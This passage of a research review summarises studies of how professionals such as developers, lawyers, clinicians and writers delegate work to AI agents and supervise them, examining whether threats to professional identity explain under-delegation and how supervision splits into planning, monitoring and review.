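How the 13 professionals checked the agent's work depended on how well they knew the task. The nine working within their expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three of the four on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions and tested what the program did. The fourth wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Checking is more productive for experts, because they can read a change quickly and are likely to spot what is wrong with it. The people least able to review the code were therefore also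 the least likely to read it, much like the novices in the study by Ma and colleagues, who were less involved than they had said.

Developers in the survey thought agents were suitable for some tasks but not others. For following a well-defined plan, 28 respondents called agents suitable and 2 called them unsuitable. For high-level planning, 13 called them suitable and 23 unsuitable, and for work that needs knowledge of the business, 2 called them suitable and 15 unsuitable. Nobody described agents as suitable for working completely on their own, even though the respondents were enthusiastic about agents. Respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6, and the researchers had recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

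Some developers seem to have been less controlling than the title suggests. In the survey, 31 mentioned using several agents, often to work on tasks in parallel, which leaves less attention for each. One observed developer had used agents to move a project to a different software framework in three days, a job he thought would have taken him two weeks, and couldn't recall finding a bug since. Each observation also lasted only 45 minutes, which is too short to show someone leaving an agent alone all afternoon, and developers may read code more carefully with a researcher watching.

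### Answering for the result

Product managers decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who build it, so delegating is already part of their job. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. The product managers mostly used assistants such as Microsoft Copilot. Among those who didn't manage other people, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 73% used it to draft or refine documents.

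Ulloa and colleagues sort the reasons for delegating or not into three groups: whether the task is part of the person's professional identity, who is accountable for the outcome, and how the choice feels to them or looks to others. One product manager had handed a newsletter to AI but still felt accountable for it, because it went out under their name and any mistake would reflect on them. Another could not trust AI's output without a quick way to check it.

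These reasons are harder to separate in practice than in a framework. A former journalist refused to let AI dilute their voice, and said this made AI no faster for them. Wanting the text to sound like oneself is a matter of identity, but it also means more rewriting, which the decision rule counts as repair time. The framework does not measure how much each reason counts. Asked what limited their use, 47% of non-managers named output quality, 37% named a lack of time to experiment, and a quarter said nothing did.

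The researchers also compared 731 people's answers with records of their Microsoft 365 Copilot use. The correlation between reported and recorded use was only 0.37. Some of the mismatch may come from other AI tools, which the records left out, but the low correlation is still a reason to treat self-reported frequencies as rough estimates.

Lawyers worry about accountability more concretely, because a missed error can lose a client a great deal of money. For *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, Curl spoke to ten lawyers at seven of the top 20 firms in a well-known industry ranking. One senior associate had asked a junior colleague to double-check AI analysis that was vital to a case, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved. Several lawyers were glad to use AI for emails, because they already knew what they wanted to say and could see at once whether the draft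 matched.

One of Curl's lawyers also varied his approach by client. For clients who wanted cheap work and didn't need perfection, he used AI more and verified only the important parts. For a client who wanted every possible argument pursued, he worked by hand and used AI only to look for unusual legal theories. In effect, he was adjusting to how much an error would matter. A partner suggested that corporate lawyers in the firm had adopted AI faster than litigators for a similar reason, since litigators' opponents search every document for mistakes.

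Other lawyers hadn't compared the options at all. One associate had never tried her firm's internal AI model because she had "heard such bad things", and another was too busy to work out what AI might be useful for. They are therefore more likely to be under-delegating than the litigator who reads everything. Curl thinks even lawyers who understood AI's value were missing out on some of it.

*Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar boundary in interviews with 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on matters such as acquisitions and compliance. The lawyers used AI to draft and polish text, but concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and liability made them wary of using it to verify facts, such as whether a company's statement about its owners matches the shareholder records in another document. Inexperience with AI can't be the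 whole explanation, since 11 of the 18 used it frequently or very frequently. But 13 had practised for two years or less, so the study offers little evidence about senior lawyers, who may have more to lose and more authority to decide.

Most of these lawyers were describing assistants rather than agents. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 professional-services organisations, in which only 15% used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to. When Thomson Reuters asked lawyers why they might hesitate to use agents for legal tasks, the most common answer was a general fear of the unknown, followed by the need for careful monitoring. One US lawyer was comfortable prompting AI and reviewing the result, but felt that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far". This lawyer could still review a finished document produced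 by an agent, so the objection applies more strongly to agents that send emails or file documents before anyone has seen them.

Evidence from consulting and accounting is thinner. Nöcker (2026) interviewed 18 experts at consulting firms in Germany for a student thesis and found that generative AI helped consultants mainly by speeding up research and content production. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which introduces a test of AI on accounting tasks, cites a Stanford survey of 277 accountants. The accountants said AI improved the quality of their work, but they worried about data security and their jobs. Neither source has much detail on how closely people supervise agents.

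### Agents in name, assistants in the clinic

In healthcare, the label "agent" may be a poor guide to how a system is used. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people involved with healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025. Most develop, study or manage such systems, and only a few are practising clinicians. They didn't agree on what "agentic" means. Nearly all said the systems in use need continuous human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous".

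Participants gave both legal and technical reasons for not letting AI systems act alone. Doctors remain responsible for what happens to a patient whether or not they follow a system's advice, so they have little to gain from giving up control. The systems were also unreliable. A professor of medicine described asking a group of agents more than once which clinical trials the same patient could join, and sometimes getting four trials and sometimes none.

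Agents were more common in billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval, where mistakes are less likely to injure anyone. Even there, an agent may take over only a small part of the job. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, and if an agent fills in the forms, someone still has to arrange the rest. A hospital that uses its agent only for the forms may already be using it for everything it can do.

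A task can be worth handing over even if someone has to approve all of the result, as one participant's account of a single tool suggests. The tool helps clinicians program the implants used in deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses to the brain. The participant said it cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, even though the clinician still reviewed every change before it took effect.

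### Scientists and the cost of checking

In Anthropic's interviews with 125 scientists, a mathematician said that after verifying AI's output, the total time came out about the same. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews, and the scientists mostly used AI for reviewing literature, writing and coding. Yet 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, including with generating hypotheses. Attachment to the work probably doesn't explain their limited use, since so many would have shared its most interesting parts with a better system.

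In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, a 2026 study, 15 researchers described their reasoning aloud as they worked. Eleven of them had to keep re-establishing trust by checking, which doesn't fit the Google Maps story. This may be because an engineer returns to the same code every day and learns where Claude tends to go wrong, while a researcher starting on a new question has no such experience to rely on.

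*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) reports interviews with four people, all of whom wanted decisions, interpretation and validation to stay with a person. An academic hoped AI would be an intellectual equal, while those in industry preferred a reliable junior colleague who asks before acting. Four interviews are only an illustration, but they suggest that some professionals see an agent's questions as part of doing the job well.

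### What the occupations share

In every occupation covered here, people are more willing to let AI carry out work than make decisions. Wheeler and colleagues found much the same among US adults in general. They suggest that users should be able to have an agent carry out a task and set points where it must ask for approval.

The occupations differ most in how easily someone can discover and undo a mistake. A developer can run tests and restore yesterday's version of the code. A lawyer often has to reread the source documents to check for mistakes, and a clinician may not be able to undo one. So reading everything before it goes out could waste time on a prototype but be sensible for a contract, even if both people give the same reasons for doing it. The occupations also differ in what employers permit, and some of the lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers in Anthropic's interviews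 couldn't use AI at work at all.

Most of the evidence on how professionals use agents comes from software development. Interviews in other fields are mainly about assistants, so they show what people expect from agents more than how they work with them. Anthropic and Microsoft ran three of the largest studies, on tools they sell. Most of the interviews took place in 2025, and newer models are far better than the ones people were using then, so a complaint about accuracy may have been fair at the time but be out of date now.

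### With the tools of 2026

Later studies still find developers supervising agents closely, though not everywhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) covers 17 developers, mostly at well-funded technology companies where the cost of running agents hardly affected their decisions. They still delegated relatively small tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so its habits may explain much of this pattern.

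*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to the permissions they gave agents. Some interviewees watched their agents work, while one instead declared certain folders and commands off limits in advance. Another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one, because the user ends up as a sort of maintenance worker for the AI. One practitioner, under pressure to deliver, had almost given up reviewing the agent's work. Some people in the study may be delegating too little, but this practitioner was probably delegating too much, since a deadline is a poor reason to trust an agent more.

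*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed experienced developers on their own tasks, also treats supervision as substantial work in itself, even as developers hand over more of the coding. The interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* ended in August, before METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. None of these studies shows whether people have come to supervise agents less closely since then.

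Beliefs about what AI can do seem to have shifted. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that in Anthropic's April 2026 survey of Claude users, about a third said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline overstates these results, which show only that about half of users put the share at 30% or more. Still, in August 2025, more than half of Anthropic's staff had put it at 20% or less. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is unknown.

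Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. This suggests that people don't always keep important work for themselves. It needn't contradict the interviews, since a lawyer can have Claude draft an important clause and still decide what it says.

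## Does handing over work threaten professional identity?

Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are through their occupation, skills and standing. Anthropic thought its interviewees were protecting this identity when they kept the tasks central to their occupation for themselves. The marketing professor Stefano Puntoni goes further in Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology — It’s Psychology*, a summary of an April 2026 webinar. He argues that agents challenge people's sense of self because they do work that only skilled professionals used to do, and that organisations often make a costly mistake by overlooking this. The summary gives no figures on how much delegation this prevents.

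Professional identity is a plausible cause of under-delegation, but its effect is hard to isolate because the tasks people care about most are often also the hardest to explain to an agent and to check.

### What an identity threat is

In 2011 the organisational scholar Jennifer Petriglieri defined an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to the value, meaning or practice of an identity. Suppose the analyst at the appliance maker takes pride in making sense of messy market data. If an agent starts producing the heat pump report, colleagues may come to see that skill as ordinary, which makes the identity less valuable. The identity's meaning may also change as the analyst's job becomes writing briefs for software. The analyst also gets fewer chances to interpret data, so the identity is harder to practise.

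In Petriglieri's theory, people whose identity is threatened can protect it, for example by disparaging the threat, or change it, by giving it a new meaning or caring less about it. Refusing to hand over work is only one possible response, and the theory alone doesn't predict that people will choose it.

In 2021, Mirbabaie and colleagues applied the idea to AI at work. Their model covers changes to the work itself and the loss of skills, expertise, status and control over how the work gets done.

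An identity threat differs from the fear of losing one's job and from doubt about the quality of an agent's work, although one person can feel all three. A job guarantee would reassure an analyst who fears dismissal, and a good track record would reassure one who expects the agent to get the growth rates wrong. Neither would help an analyst who feels that the agent has taken the part that made the job worth doing, and the good track record might make that feeling worse. If so, better agents should reduce doubts about quality but increase the threat to identity.

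The argument that identity causes under-delegation has four steps:

1. Professionals define themselves partly by certain tasks.
2. Agents can do those tasks.
3. Handing the tasks over feels like a loss.
4. People therefore keep them, or supervise the agent closely, even when delegating would be better.

### Engineers who no longer write the code

The best evidence for the first three steps comes from software engineering. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it began promoting AI tools. Most used Claude Code or Claude Desktop. All but two had worked in the industry for at least ten years, so they had formed their idea of the job well before AI could write software.

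One engineer said that writing code was "sort of who I was", and that he now prompted an AI and read its output. Another had been proud of how fast he could navigate a large codebase, a skill he had worked hard on but that no longer mattered much. A third no longer felt that he had made the finished product. AI could almost certainly do the work they described. A manager at the company mentioned a developer who hadn't written a line of code in a month.

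Alami and colleagues found signs of a disrupted craft identity in all ten software engineers, but in only one of the other 11 participants, an architect. They suggest that the disruption is greatest where AI takes over the work in which people use their expertise. Testers, who are skilled at judging software rather than writing it, could see AI as a complement, and one said she really liked working with it. Senior managers worried about other things, such as who would be accountable for mistakes.

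The contrast between occupations is striking, but "ten out of ten" is weaker evidence than it sounds. A participant counted if a single passage in a 50-minute interview fitted the category, and the interviewers asked participants directly about their concerns and how it felt to be responsible for code they hadn't written. The figure is evidence that the feeling was common among these engineers, but it doesn't measure how strong the feeling was or how much they thought about it on an ordinary working day.

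Not everyone feels this loss. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, people who delegated more were more optimistic about the meaning of their work, though they may already have been enthusiastic about AI.

### Cancer specialists who feared becoming "AI babysitters"

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year following the introduction of an AI planning tool at a North American hospital system. The tool drafts radiation treatment plans, which have to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Specialists review and adjust the drafts, and a person approves every plan, so the tool is closer to an assistant than an agent. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans). The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched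 people think aloud as they worked.

Early in the year, participants called the tool a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" or bystanders in their own practice. According to Ehsan and colleagues, they expected to keep their jobs but feared that the jobs would lose their meaning. This is good evidence that professionals can feel their identity is threatened without fearing unemployment, at least in a field with only about 5,000 doctors in the United States.

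However, participants in the same study relied on the tool more as the months passed, and their worries grew alongside that reliance. This is evidence against the idea that people respond to such worries by keeping the work. One dosimetrist used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. She found it tempting to accept a decent plan that arrived so quickly. Planning became 15% faster, which pleased the administrators.

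A minority held some work back. One specialist made at least one plan a week without the tool to stay in practice, and another did a weekly session of manual work that was officially recorded as quality assurance. A senior doctor ignored the tool's plan in a difficult case with unusual anatomy because it didn't account for the patient's circumstances. That decision was a judgment about quality, and it would make sense even for a doctor with no attachment to planning.

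At this hospital, the sense of loss seems to have developed after people had handed over much of the work, which makes it look more like a consequence of delegation than a barrier to it. If identity threat were what kept people from delegating, we would expect it to come first and limit how much they relied on the tool. The study can't settle the question because it had no comparison group and staff may have had little say in whether to use the tool, which the hospital had chosen. The researchers also ran workshops about eroding expertise during the study, which probably encouraged participants to think of their experience in those terms.

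### Writers who see AI as both rival and collaborator

A person can also feel threatened by AI and work closely with it at the same time. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) reports a survey of 403 writing professionals in the United States, including technical writers, marketers, journalists and authors. Separate questions measured how far they saw AI as a rival at work and how far they saw it as a collaborator.

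Varanasi and colleagues sorted the writers into four groups. The largest, with 146 people, scored high on both rivalry and collaboration. Another 108 saw AI mainly as a collaborator, 84 mainly as a rival, and 65 as neither. So most of the writers who saw AI as a rival also saw it as a collaborator. These numbers don't measure how common each attitude is in the profession, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative views of AI.

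Writers who scored high on seeing AI as both a rival and a collaborator used it for most kinds of task almost as much as those who saw it only as a collaborator. A sense of rivalry therefore needn't keep people from using AI. Writers who felt more rivalry also tended to have put more effort into their own skills since AI arrived, including thinking, storytelling and persuading clients. Some writers hoped this would set them apart from colleagues who depended on AI.

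Writers who saw AI mainly as a rival used it least, as the identity argument predicts. They also rated it as the least capable, and 23% of them worked in places that discouraged AI, the highest share of any group. Poets and authors were more likely to be in this group than technical writers. People in the group may have avoided AI because it threatened them, because it wasn't much good at their kind of writing, or because their employers and clients didn't want it. The comparison is harder to interpret because collaboration was measured partly by whether people thought they must collaborate with AI to get good results. Anyone who thinks that is likely to use AI a lot, whatever they feel about their identity.

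Across all four groups, writers used AI least for tasks in which they considered themselves expert. They used it most for tasks that were difficult, repetitive, inessential to their role or outside their expertise. This fits the idea that people keep the work that defines them, but the decision rule can also explain it. Experts work quickly and well in their specialism, so AI saves them less time there. But they are also the best at checking the result, which should make delegation more attractive to them. The survey didn't measure how long the tasks took or how good the results were, so it can't show which tasks the writers should have handed over.

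### Do people who feel threatened keep their work?

The Danish interviews offer a rough test, because Alami and colleagues also recorded how each participant used AI. Only three of the 21 ran automated workflows in which an agent carried out several steps and a person intervened at set points. All three were software engineers, the group in which everyone showed signs of a disrupted identity. One of them was the engineer who said that writing code was who he was.

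Five of the ten engineers and three of the other 11 participants either delegated substantial tasks or had automated workflows. Engineers have more work that suits a coding agent, so this doesn't show that feeling threatened makes people delegate more. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that feeling threatened stops people from delegating. Comparing threatened and unthreatened engineers would be more informative, but every engineer in this sample felt threatened.

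Two of the clearest refusals came from testers who feared for their jobs, and the researchers found a disrupted craft identity in none of the three testers. A test manager decided against more advanced uses of AI because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for her than for others. As she put it, "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". A test engineer wouldn't connect AI directly to other systems, and he also gave fear of being fired as his reason.

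Some engineers did keep work for themselves. One began each day by coding without AI, and a junior colleague limited how much he delegated so he wouldn't forget his skills. They wanted to remain competent, as did the engineer at Anthropic who sometimes solved a problem by hand. Overall, Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI. They attribute limited use mainly to compliance rules, to AI being less useful in some roles than others, and to the demands of everyday work.

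### A survey of 2,257 employees

A much larger survey also found little sign that identity threat keeps people from using AI. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, analysed answers from 2,257 employees of a single organisation, including analysts, consultants, managers and directors. The survey used five-point scales to measure four kinds of perceived threat, drawn from the model of Mirbabaie and colleagues. It also asked employees about the autonomy, skill variety, task significance and feedback in their jobs.

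Reich and colleagues then tested whether these answers predicted three things: whether people used AI at work at all, how often they used it, and how long they had been using it. They call the last two "depth of use". Each model included all four threats and all four job features, so each figure below shows the association that remains after allowing for the other seven. An odds ratio above 1 means people who scored higher were more likely to use AI. The other two columns show standardised coefficients, where 0 means no association and 1 would be very strong.

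| Predictor | Uses AI at all (odds ratio) | How often | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks and responsibilities because of AI | 0.98 | 0.06* | 0.17* |
| Loss of control over work | 1.12* | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Loss of skills and expertise | 1.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Loss of status or position | 0.90 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Variety of skills used (for comparison) | 1.37* | 0.15* | 0.13* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

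Worries about losing status and losing expertise are the closest to the identity argument. Worry about expertise did not predict use. Worry about status was associated with slightly less use on all three measures, but none of these associations was statistically significant. Reich and colleagues still suggest that concerns about identity may discourage sustained use. That remains possible, but any effect is probably small, because even the most negative value in the 95% confidence interval for length of use (−0.18 to 0.00) would be a weak association.

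The two threats that predicted AI use unexpectedly predicted more of it. People who felt they were losing control were slightly more likely to use AI, but this result only just passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.044), and about one of the 24 coefficients across the three models would pass by chance. The association between added responsibilities and longer use is better supported. But the survey measured changed work as an increase in tasks and responsibilities, which describes workload as much as a threat to identity. Using AI for a long time may also lead to more responsibilities, since employers often expect more from people who have better tools.

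Of the eight predictors, only the variety of skills in a person's job was associated with more AI use on all three measures, presumably because people with varied jobs find more occasions to use it. But together the eight predictors explained only 3% of the variation in how often people used AI and 4% of the variation in how long they had used it.

Most respondents didn't feel very threatened. Average worry about status ranged from 1.84 among directors to 2.31 among analysts, well below the midpoint of 3. The association might be stronger in an organisation whose staff felt more threatened. The lower worry among directors also counts against the idea that senior professionals have the most identity to lose, although directors may have more secure positions.

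The survey has a more basic limitation for the study of under-delegation, because its measure of depth of use doesn't capture how much work people delegate. Someone who has asked a chatbot to polish emails several times a day for over two years would get the highest possible score, while someone who started handing whole projects to an agent last month would score near the bottom for length of use. So identity threat could still affect how much authority people give an agent without affecting how often they use it.

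### Which tasks people want to hand over

Surveys about individual tasks come closer to measuring delegation, though they record what workers want rather than what they do. In 2025 Shao and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement, from tasks that AI handles alone to tasks that depend on a person throughout. Their study covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

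That gap could mean workers keep tasks they could safely hand over. But workers may also know things about their jobs that the experts don't, such as how often a routine request has a hidden complication. The wording of the questions also affects what the answers mean. A later study that adapted the Stanford questions asked how much of the worker's collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who answers "a lot" is stating a belief about AI, and may not particularly want to stay involved.

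The later study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), collected 620 ratings from 202 US workers on 171 tasks from their own occupations. It started from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them find pointless. Workers rated how far each task felt pointless, unnecessary, unrelated to the organisation's goals, embarrassing to explain or done only for appearances. They also said how much of the task they would want AI to do if AI could do all of it.

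The more meaningless a task felt, the more people wanted to hand it over. A one-standard-deviation rise in meaninglessness was associated with a 0.39-point rise in the wish to automate, on a five-point scale. Ratings of meaning also varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. If people do protect an identity, they may protect a few tasks within an occupation and be glad to hand over the rest.

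However, workers also thought that meaningless tasks needed less human involvement, so it is difficult to tell whether they wanted to keep meaningful tasks because they valued them or because they thought AI would do them badly. The measure of meaninglessness adds to the difficulty, since one of its five statements was that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. Mistakes in such a task would presumably do little harm, which is itself a reason to delegate it under the decision rule. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can feel pointless and still matter to the organisation, for example because it keeps the organisation within the law. People may be too ready to hand over such tasks.

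Wheeler and colleagues asked US adults how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do a given activity completely. After allowing for trust in the AI, privacy concerns and other factors, each extra point of worry went with a fall of 0.077 points in how much of the activity people wanted AI to do, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point of trust went with a rise of 0.473. Moving from no worry to extreme worry would therefore go with a fall of about 0.3 points, and moving from no trust to complete trust with a rise of about 1.9.

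Participants also said how much a task's results affected their long-term well-being or identity, and their answers had no significant association with the wish to automate. This isn't quite a test of the identity argument, because the question was about results. Someone may care a great deal about how their tax return turns out without seeing tax preparation as part of their identity. Most of the activities also came from everyday life, such as travel and household management, where professional identity hardly matters.

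Together, the surveys suggest that people prefer to keep tasks they find meaningful, but that trust in the AI has a much bigger effect on whether they delegate. People also don't always act on their preferences. Anthropic's staff tended to keep work that excited them, but more than half of the work they did with Claude's help was work they would have enjoyed doing themselves.

### A preference or a misjudgment?

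Keeping an enjoyable task can be reasonable. In the earlier example, delegating the market report saves about two hours when an undetected error wastes ten. An analyst who knows this but still writes the report by hand gives up two hours for the pleasure of the work, much as people accept lower pay for a more interesting job. It would be odd to call that a mistake if the analyst is self-employed. If the analyst has a salary, the employer pays for most of those two hours and might prefer to have them back, so the choice may be wrong for the firm even if it is right for the analyst.

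An analyst who keeps the report because she wrongly believes the agent fails half the time would change her mind if she had accurate information, but the analyst who enjoys the work would not. In principle, researchers could therefore tell preferences from misjudgments by giving people reliable evidence about an agent's performance and seeing whether they then delegate.

An identity threat may be hard to distinguish from doubt about quality, though, because it could affect what people believe about an agent's work. Petriglieri's theory suggests that people protect an identity by disparaging whatever threatens it. An analyst may look harder for flaws in an agent's drafts than in a colleague's, and sincerely report that the agent's are poor. This could explain why the writers who saw AI mainly as a rival also rated it least capable, but their ratings are equally consistent with AI having been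 worse at the kind of writing they did. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's ratings of an agent with its measured performance on their own tasks.

Some of the distrust may come from identity, so identity shouldn't be dismissed just because trust is the better predictor in surveys. But this version of the argument has the least direct evidence, and anyone who uses it to explain away a professional's complaints about an agent should first check whether the complaints are true.

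### Rebuilding an identity around directing and reviewing

Professionals might also adapt. An engineer who defines the job as solving customers' problems loses little when an agent writes the code, and can take pride in directing it well. Several people at the Danish company had moved in this direction. One spoke of delivering software rather than code, and others saw themselves as coordinating AI or guarding the overall design. One engineer thought his contribution was noticing what was missing from a solution.

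This seems easier for people whose work already consisted of directing others. An architect at the company was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" who could build prototypes. Yet he also complained that AI was taking away all the fun parts and leaving him a "prompt monkey", so people can evidently adapt and still feel the loss. Other participants put up with the loss without finding a new way to see themselves. An engineer said that no longer enjoying coding was "not a nice feeling", but he carried on using AI. Whether people adapt or merely endure may not matter much for under-delegation, since they hand over the work either way.

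How people respond to AI may also depend on the role it appears to play. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with interviewing experience each conducted three simulated interviews, two of them with an AI that suggested follow-up questions. Participants welcomed the AI as a support but resisted it when they saw it as a competitor or an assessor of their performance.

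An identity built around reviewing could also lead professionals to under-delegate. Partway through the hospital study, the researchers added a display that showed how colleagues had handled similar cases, including when they had overridden the AI. One physicist said that "watching AI mess up is a treat", and that seeing colleagues step in reassured him that he was still needed. Someone who feels needed because they catch errors has a reason to keep checking every step, even after errors have become rare. None of these studies tests whether professionals do this. If they do, identity might contribute more to close supervision than to outright refusal to delegate, and professionals who seem to have adapted well could still be under-delegating.

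### The missing causal evidence

The evidence supports the first three steps of the argument for at least some professionals, especially software engineers. The last step, that people keep work because handing it over threatens their identity, has weak support. The interviews and surveys record both feelings and use but can't show which influences the other. The hospital study followed people over time, but everyone had the same tool, so it can't show how the specialists would have felt or worked without it.

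A convincing test would vary only how threatening the agent seems. Researchers could give analysts an agent with a known track record and have a random half first reflect on what their own expertise contributes, which should make the agent less threatening. Both groups would have the same deadline, pay and responsibility for errors. If the group that reflected felt more secure and handed over more of the report, or checked fewer of the agent's steps, identity would be at least part of the cause of under-delegation.

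The researchers would also need to record how long each report took and how many errors remained in it. Otherwise they could show that identity makes people delegate less, but not that it makes them delegate too little.

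## Why do people supervise agents step by step?

People might approve an agent's actions one at a time to protect their professional identity. They might also do it because the product prompts them for approval, because they like control, because a machine's mistakes put them off more than a person's, or because work seems better when they have overseen it.

### From autopilots to coding agents

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied how people oversee machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. He divided this work, which he called human supervisory control, into five stages. The supervisor plans by setting the goal, constraints and overall approach, then teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and, if necessary, intervenes by revising the commands or taking over. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened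 and applies the lesson to the next plan.

*The Work Behind Delegation*, from September 2026, adapts this model to coding agents. The researchers watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, work on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise agents. One participant was adding a dashboard and a delete feature, and a similar, invented task illustrates the stages.

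Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers delete their accounts. She writes a plan: customers must confirm the deletion, the shop must keep old invoices, the agent must not touch the payment code, and three tests must pass. She asks the agent to look for gaps in the plan and revises it twice. The coding agent can then act on the plan as written, whereas an autopilot would need commands it could execute. Planning and the first round of teaching therefore become one stage.

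While an agent works for 25 minutes, a user reads its reasoning for the first five, sees nothing odd and starts planning another feature. The participants regarded waiting as a separate stage, one that Sheridan's model lacks. One participant used the time to plan and brief the next piece of work, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

When the agent finishes, she reviews the result, a step that participants also treated as separate from monitoring. All three tests pass, but a customer who has deleted an account still gets the newsletter. She tells the agent to fix that, and corrects a misspelt button label herself because it's quicker than explaining the problem. She then adds a line to the project's instruction file saying that changes to accounts must also update the mailing list. In Sheridan's model, only the supervisor learns from experience, but here the agent can also use the lesson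 next time.

If she had supervised the agent step by step, she would have spent all 25 minutes approving actions. She might have stopped it from wiping real customer records during a test. But she could easily have missed the newsletter problem, because the agent's mistake was to leave something out, and a missing action never comes up for approval.

### Where the effort goes

The same researchers analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from May to August 2026. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they collected 1,114 passages about supervision. A third of these (366) were about reviewing finished work, 230 about updating instruction files and other reusable material, and 204 about planning. Only 73 were about monitoring an agent as it worked.

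These figures are counts of passages and don't measure time spent, and people may have more to write about a clever way of reviewing code than about watching a screen. The researchers also chose threads that discussed supervision at length, which leaves out developers who rarely think about it. Still, these developers seem to put a lot of thought into the work before and after a run.

Many planned more carefully at the start to save effort later. Their plans listed things the agent should not do, files it was allowed to change and a test that would show when it had finished. Some said that a good plan let them leave agents to work unsupervised, in one case for days at a time.

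Others had software do the supervising. One developer had models from several companies audit each other's work, because each missed different problems. Another set up a program that ran the most relevant test after every edit and reported any failure to the agent, so that the agent wouldn't build more edits on a broken one. The program still checks every step, but it takes none of the developer's time once it is set up.

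Developers also did some checking themselves even when they could have automated it. Several read the agent's code or reasoning to understand the system they were building, and one periodically rewrote a risky function by hand for the same reason. *The Work Behind Delegation* did not measure whether these habits saved time or reduced errors.

### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

People begin some of this supervision when they write the brief. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own company to imagine managing a new team member. Each participant chose a project lasting a few months, such as creating a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a home renovation. They then wrote two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI that could search the internet, run code and write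 documents. They had 20 minutes for each brief, and the order varied.

The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175. People had the same time limit for both, so the difference in length doesn't measure how much longer they would spend briefing an AI in ordinary work.

The instructions also differed in content. Participants gave the colleague a goal, the reasons for it and some open questions, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass. They compare the instructions for the AI to laying "railway tracks". All 16 participants specified in detail what the AI should produce, eight told it where to look for information, and about half set rules for when it had to check in. The participant planning a renovation listed government departments and even social media posts for the AI to consult. He would have cut the list for a person, since he wouldn't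 hire someone who didn't know where to look.

A researcher planning a literature review felt that giving an AI a list of instructions had a "finality", so she added points at which it had to wait for her approval. A designer asked for a report every day. Both planned this close supervision before the AI had done anything wrong. Several participants also hoped that check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up, which would be a reason to have them even if the AI made no mistakes.

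Participants expected the AI to follow instructions literally and keep going when it should stop to ask. One engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple.

The longer briefs for AI may have been sensible, since even a new colleague has been through a hiring process and can pick up unwritten knowledge by talking to people. But participants never ran their briefs on an AI, so the study is evidence only of what they believed an AI needs. The most advanced models at the time included Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best. The participants were also experienced AI users at a large technology company, where they rarely had to think about running costs.

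### How a tight brief can limit an agent

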